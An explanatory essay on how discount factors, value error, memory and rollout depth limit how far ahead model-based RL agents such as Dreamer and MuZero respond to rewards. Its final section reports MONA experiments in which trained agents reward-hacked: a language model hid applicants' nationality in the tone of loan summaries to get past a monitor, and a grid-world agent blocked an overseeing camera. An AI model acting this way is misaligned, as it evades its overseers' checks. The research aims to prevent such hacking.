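Suppose two actions differ only in that one leads to a reward of 1 after d steps. Their true values then differ by γ^d. If the agent's estimate of this difference is off by 0.1 in favour of the worse action, the agent chooses correctly only when γ^d is above 0.1. This holds for delays of up to about 766 steps at γ = 0.997 and about 229 steps at γ = 0.99.

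| Error in the comparison | Longest delay at γ = 0.99 | Longest delay at γ = 0.997 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69 steps | 231 steps |
| 0.1 | 229 steps | 766 steps |
| 0.01 | 458 steps | 1,533 steps |

Better value estimates extend the range slowly. Halving the error adds only one half-life.

In the table, the higher discount factor gives a longer delay at every level of error, but raising γ usually changes the error too. If the error grows in proportion to the discount horizon, it rises from 0.1 at γ = 0.99 to 0.33 at γ = 0.997. The longest delay at which the agent responds to rewards then increases from 229 steps to about 366, less than half the 766 in the table. If the error grows more than fivefold, the longest delay falls below 229 steps. This is one possible explanation for DreamerV2's better score in *Montezuma's Revenge* with γ = 0.99.

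A real critic's errors vary, so the limit is gradual. If the error in the comparison is random and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent picks the better action 84% of the time at a delay of 766 steps and 69% of the time at 997 steps. A systematic error is worse because the agent makes the same mistake on every visit.

The calculation also assumes that the action decides whether the agent gets the reward at all, but many mistakes only delay it. If the worse action delays the reward by one step, the two values differ by γ^d · (1−γ), which is never more than 0.003 at γ = 0.997. An error of 0.1 hides that difference even when the reward is very close. A single wasted step matters little, but an agent that makes this mistake in every state never reaches the reward.

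A lower discount factor can help discourage wasted steps. At γ = 0.99, one wasted step can reduce the discounted value of a reward of 1 by as much as 0.01, and this reduction stays larger than at γ = 0.997 until the reward is about 171 steps away.

### Small gaps or uneven gaps?

The *action gap* is the difference in value between the best action and the second-best. Van Seijen and colleagues tested whether low discount factors fail because they make the action gaps for distant rewards too small for the agent to detect. They rejected this explanation in favour of another.

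One experiment used a chain of 50 states with an end point on each side, where moving left is the best action in every state at any discount factor. Training swept over all the states and actions, so a lack of exploration couldn't cause a failure. The test was whether the trained agent preferred "left" in every state. The value function was either a table or a sum of features that each covered 2, 3 or 5 neighbouring states. In principle, the features could represent any set of values exactly.

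The agent did well at every discount factor when it used a table, so small gaps between action values alone didn't stop it from learning the right choice. When it used shared features, its performance dropped sharply once the discount factor fell below some threshold, which was higher when each feature covered more states.

To test the small-gap explanation, the researchers multiplied all the rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times as large. Performance hardly changed. They also added rewards that raised all the values by 100, which made the gaps smaller relative to the values, and again saw no significant change.

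The first of these results is weaker than it looks. With a linear value function that starts at zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplies every estimate and every error by 100, so the ranking of the actions can't change. The test rules out an error of fixed size but not one that grows with the rewards, so the 0.1 in the calculation above is best understood as a tenth of the reward at stake.

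Van Seijen and colleagues propose that the trouble with low discount factors arises because the gap in value between the best action and the next best varies greatly from state to state. In a simple chain where every move succeeds and the only reward is 1 at the goal, stepping towards the goal from n moves away is worth γ^(n−1) and stepping away is worth γ^(n+1), where γ is the discount factor. The gap next to the goal is about 175 times the gap 49 steps further back at γ = 0.9, but only 1.6 times as large at γ = 0.99. Training that aims for a similar error in every state may therefore leave an error too small to affect the agent's choice near the goal but large enough to make it choose wrongly far away. They present this as a possible explanation that needs further experiments.

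Their remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value, which makes the gap −2 ln γ at every distance. A small constant inside the logarithm keeps it finite when the value is zero. The user sets this constant by choosing a number of steps, k, and rewards more than about k steps away become hard to represent accurately.

On the chain, the change removed the failure at low discount factors. The same change was then made to DQN, a standard Atari agent without a world model. Among discount factors from 0.84 to 0.99 tested on six games, 0.99 was best for ordinary DQN and 0.96 for the logarithmic version. A discount of 0.96 has a horizon of 25 steps, but the logarithmic version's setting of k = 100 lets the agent represent a reward 100 steps away, which has a weight of 1.7%.

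Both explanations could hold for MuZero and DreamerV3. At γ = 0.997, gaps at different distances are fairly even over 50 steps but differ by a factor of 20 over 1,000. Ordinary value error therefore seems the more likely obstacle within a few hundred steps, though uneven gaps could also matter beyond that.

### What the agent has to remember

An accurate critic can still miss a distant reward if the state doesn't include what the reward depends on. Suppose the agent's state is its last four frames, and pulling a lever opens a gate that the agent reaches 200 steps later. If nothing on the screen shows whether the gate is open, then four steps after the agent passes the lever, its state is the same whether or not it pulled the lever.

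The critic can give that state only one value. If the agent has pulled the lever on half its visits, the value reflects a 50% chance of an open gate. A 15-step rollout ends in such a state for both actions, so the critic's estimates are equal and cancel when the actions are compared, regardless of γ or how long the agent trains.

A memory like Dreamer's would help by carrying the fact forward to the end of the rollout. It would also help if the value targets used real rewards all the way to the gate, as MuZero's targets for Go run to the end of the game. The state just after the pull still shows the lever moving, so the critic could learn from such a target that this state is worth more. Bootstrapping after 15 steps would instead give this state the average value of the later, ambiguous state.

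If the open gate is visible from where the rollout ends, the agent needs neither. The environment itself then keeps the record.

Gathering information raises a similar problem, because an observation increases reward only through a later decision. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) studies tasks in which an agent gives up some reward to run tests before it commits to an answer. A planner that looks only a few steps ahead may count that loss but miss the benefit. The paper adds the expected reduction in uncertainty to the planner's score. At the same horizon, this matched or beat planning on rewards alone. On an 8×8 grid, it succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for rewards alone, though in one low-stakes task the agent gathered more information than it was worth. Like a value estimate, the added term stands in for rewards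 that the planner doesn't simulate.

### What the agent has experienced

The critic learns about a distant reward only if the training data, real or simulated, contain it or something like it. For example, if an agent has never found a key, its critic won't have learned to assign a high value to the corridor that leads to one.

The world model has the same weakness, which an agent's good play can mask. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained DreamerV3 and four other agents that learn from simulated experience. They froze each trained world model and used it to train a new policy from scratch with the agent's own learning method. Then they tested the new policy and the agent's original policy in the real game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

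| Agent | Policy trained along with the model | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The researchers repeated the comparison on 26 Atari games for every agent except DIAMOND. The new policies scored lower in 22 to 26 of the games, depending on the agent. Some of the few ties were in *Freeway*, where the agent gets no reward until it crosses a busy road. The tied policies in that game never earned any reward.

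Lu and colleagues suggest that the model mostly needs to be accurate for behavior close to the current policy's, and that fresh data keep correcting it as the policy changes. To test this, they froze models at different stages and continued training the original policies. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, TWISTER was less affected, Simulus didn't get worse, and STORM showed no consistent trend, so the explanation accounts for only part of the gap. They trained each agent only once, but drops of 15 to 40 points in Pong are hard to attribute to chance.

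### Does rollout depth take over in unfamiliar situations?

These limits suggest that in familiar situations, where the critic is accurate, the discount factor and the critic determine how distant a reward can be and still affect the agent's choices. They also suggest that the agent responds only to rewards inside its rollouts when the situation is unfamiliar, because the critic is no use there.

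The argument for the second half is sound in one kind of case, where someone adds a new reward to a familiar game and to the planner's objective without retraining the critic. The world model still predicts correctly how things move, but the critic's estimates don't account for the new reward, so they don't help the agent find it. The planner will pursue the reward only if a simulation reaches it. Rollout depth is therefore the limit, and a deeper search extends it.

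That case depends on the model being more accurate than the critic in the new situation. Often both are inaccurate there because they learned from the same experience. When Lu and colleagues ran the five models under an unfamiliar policy, simulated balls vanished or changed direction for no reason. If an agent simulates more steps in such a model, more of the score comes from events that would not happen.

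A critic also rarely outputs a neutral number in an unfamiliar state. If errors make its estimates for different end states vary by 5 points, they can outweigh a reward of 1 that the rollout correctly predicts on the next step. The agent then plans effectively over fewer steps than its rollout covers. Hamrick and colleagues' results fit this, since MuZero did badly when a broad search took it to unusual states, even with a perfect simulator.

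The second half of the split answer doesn't hold for Dreamer, because Dreamer doesn't simulate when it acts. In a new situation it does whatever its policy network outputs, and the rollout depth used in training sets no limit at that moment.

A deeper rollout can help by connecting the present state to one where the critic's value estimates are reliable. For example, a rollout may begin in a state unfamiliar to the critic and reach a familiar one after ten steps. If the model predicts those ten steps correctly, the critic's estimate at that state can account for rewards hundreds of steps beyond the end of the rollout, and the agent may respond to them.

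### How much lookahead a poor value estimate needs

Poor values don't always require deep search. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, show this for a policy that chooses every action at random. They collected 155 deterministic tasks with episodes of 10 to 200 steps: 67 from Atari, 55 from the Procgen games and 33 grid worlds. They listed every state in each task, sometimes tens of millions, to calculate exact values.

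In 104 of the 155 tasks, an agent follows an optimal policy if it always chooses the action that would be best if all its later actions were random. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 95 tasks, and this method also works in 80 of those. It works in only 24 of the 60 tasks where PPO failed.

So one step of lookahead was often enough, even with the values of a very bad policy. As in the example from Cheng and colleagues, the values were far too low but ranked the actions correctly. However, these were the policy's exact values, and a network with random errors could do much worse. The tasks were also short and predictable.

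Laidlaw and colleagues call their measure of difficulty the "effective horizon", but it is not a delay. It comes from a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions and follows each with m random continuations to the end of the episode. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence and repeats the process from the next state. With A actions to choose from and episodes of T steps, the whole procedure takes

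T² · A^k · m = T² · A^(k + log_A m)

steps of experience. Their effective horizon is the exponent k + log_A m, for the k and m that make it smallest while giving at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With four actions, one step of exhaustive lookahead and 64 continuations, it is 1 + 3 = 4. A value of 4 therefore doesn't mean that the agent considers four steps, because all the continuations run to the end of the episode.

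They give an example that separates the two meanings. In one task, each correct action earns a reward of 1 immediately. In another, the agent receives the same total at the end of the episode. Their measure is the same for both, although the second task delays some rewards by almost a whole episode. If only one exact sequence of actions earns any reward, the measure grows to about the length of the episode, because random continuations almost never reach the reward. With two actions and 20 steps, a random continuation after the correct first action succeeds once in 524,288 tries on average.

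The measure indicates how much experience it takes to identify the best action. It was a good guide to that, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the resulting bound and the number of steps PPO needed on the tasks it solved. It does not indicate how long a reward can be delayed before a particular agent stops acting on it.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

To measure that delay directly, a researcher could give a real agent the choice described earlier, between a reward of 1 after 5 steps and a reward of 2 after a longer delay, and lengthen the second delay until the agent switches to the smaller reward. The researcher would need to retrain the agent for every delay. If the reward were moved after training, the critic's value estimates would still be based on the old position, and the test would measure the agent's lack of experience with the new one.

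The flip alone doesn't identify the cause, so the researcher also has to change one setting at a time. The table gives the longest delay at which the agent still takes the larger reward after each change to a baseline of γ = 0.99 and a rollout depth of 15.

| Change | If the discount factor is the limit | If value error is the limit | If the value estimate contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 steps | Below 73 steps | 14 steps |
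| Retrain with γ = 0.997 | 235 steps | Hard to predict, as the error changes too | 14 steps |
| Raise the depth to 50 | 73 steps | Rises if the later states are easier to value | 49 steps |
| Remove the value estimate | 14 steps | 14 steps | 14 steps |

Changing only the depth is easier in MuZero than in Dreamer, which needs retraining for each new depth. Identifying a memory failure would require a further test, such as leaving the lever in its new position on the screen and checking whether the agent begins to pull it.

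In separate experiments, Hafner and colleagues removed the value estimate, Orsula varied the depth, and Jiang and colleagues varied the discount factor. They measured scores or planning losses, but not the delay at which a choice flips.

Van Seijen and colleagues came closer with their chain task, because they judged the agent by its choice in each state and changed only the discount factor between runs. Their agent had no world model, so the experiment could not test the effect of rollout depth.

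*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (De-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin et al., 2026) also uses a definition based on decisions. Its planner buys and sells electricity based on price forecasts and replans as new data arrive. The paper defines the "effective planning horizon" as the horizon beyond which further information no longer changes the planner's decisions.

They point out that this horizon can be short even when the forecasts are perfect. A battery that charges and discharges quickly can finish its cycle before tomorrow's prices matter, but a slow one has to start earlier. The task itself can therefore limit the horizon, so a researcher who finds an early flip should first check that the distant reward depends on the present action. When forecasts were uncertain, the most profitable horizon became shorter as the forecast errors grew, as in the theory for learned models.

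### Limiting foresight on purpose

Some people would like an agent to be short-sighted, so that it can't carry out long plans that its overseers fail to understand. Shortening the rollouts doesn't achieve this if the agent uses a learned value estimate, because that estimate includes rewards from after the rollout ends. When MBPO used one-step rollouts, for example, its critic still estimated the rewards from all later steps.

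To limit how far ahead the agent's choices are shaped, a developer has to stop later rewards from affecting the training of earlier actions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) did this in *MONA* to prevent *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers don't want. They targeted hacks that take several steps, where an early action prepares for a later one.

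Their method trains each action only on the reward for that step, which amounts to γ = 0. To keep the agent useful, an overseer adds an *approval* reward, a judgement of how much the action will help later on. The agent therefore maximises

r + approval

while a planner with a one-step rollout maximises r + γV. The two have the same form, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value of the next state under the best policy, their agent behaves optimally. Training on one step at a time doesn't have to produce short-sighted behaviour. The foresight comes from the overseer's predictions, whereas a critic learns V from the rewards that follow.

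Cheng and colleagues use a similar formula to speed up learning. Their agent starts with a low discount factor and a guess at future value, then gradually raises the discount factor and drops the guess. That last stage restores the influence of later rewards, so it would defeat the purpose of MONA.

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. It first summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time.

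With ordinary training, the reward for the decision also shaped the summary. The agent learned to describe the same facts in a more negative tone for applicants of one nationality, and its decisions followed the tone. Changing only the stated nationality made its performance fall sharply. The MONA agent received the same rewards, but the reward for the decision didn't affect the training of the summary. It did about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. The result held over five training runs of each kind.

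A small grid world shows the effect of changing only the horizon. The agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. The agent can collect two rewards by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent did what the designers wanted, but with a long enough horizon it blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but at some horizons it still did the task well without blocking the camera.

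In this grid world, the number of optimised steps limits foresight. The plan ends in the overseer's approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that doesn't cheat, so the second reward can influence the agent only if it falls within the optimised steps. Rollout depth is thus a limit when the estimate at the end contains no information from later rewards, whereas Dreamer's critic does contain this information.

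Setting γ to 0 isn't enough if the approval depends on outcomes. In another version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as the approval for that summary. The agent soon learned to hide nationality in the tone again, because the approval brought the later reward back into the training of the earlier action.

By the same logic, cutting Dreamer's rollout to one step would still leave the critic V in the target, r + γV. To stop later rewards from shaping the agent's choices, the developer would also have to drop V or train it on something other than those rewards. MuZero would need a further change, because its policy learns to imitate a search that adds up rewards over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues didn't test either kind of agent.

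A low discount factor shrinks later rewards without excluding them, so a large enough reward can still affect the agent's choice. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000 that is 50 steps away counts for about 5 and outweighs an immediate reward of 1. A fixed cut-off after ten steps would exclude that reward whatever its size. A cut-off longer than one step introduces a complication, because the later actions inside it were themselves trained on rewards further ahead.

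None of this guarantees short-sighted behaviour. The agent may already have long-range habits from imitating people, or it may learn the first stage of a hack because that stage happens to be rewarded immediately. It still has a reason to mislead whoever gives the approval. A longer horizon can also lower the reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that optimises over one step gets a reward of 91, the maximum possible, while one that optimises over two steps gets −91.
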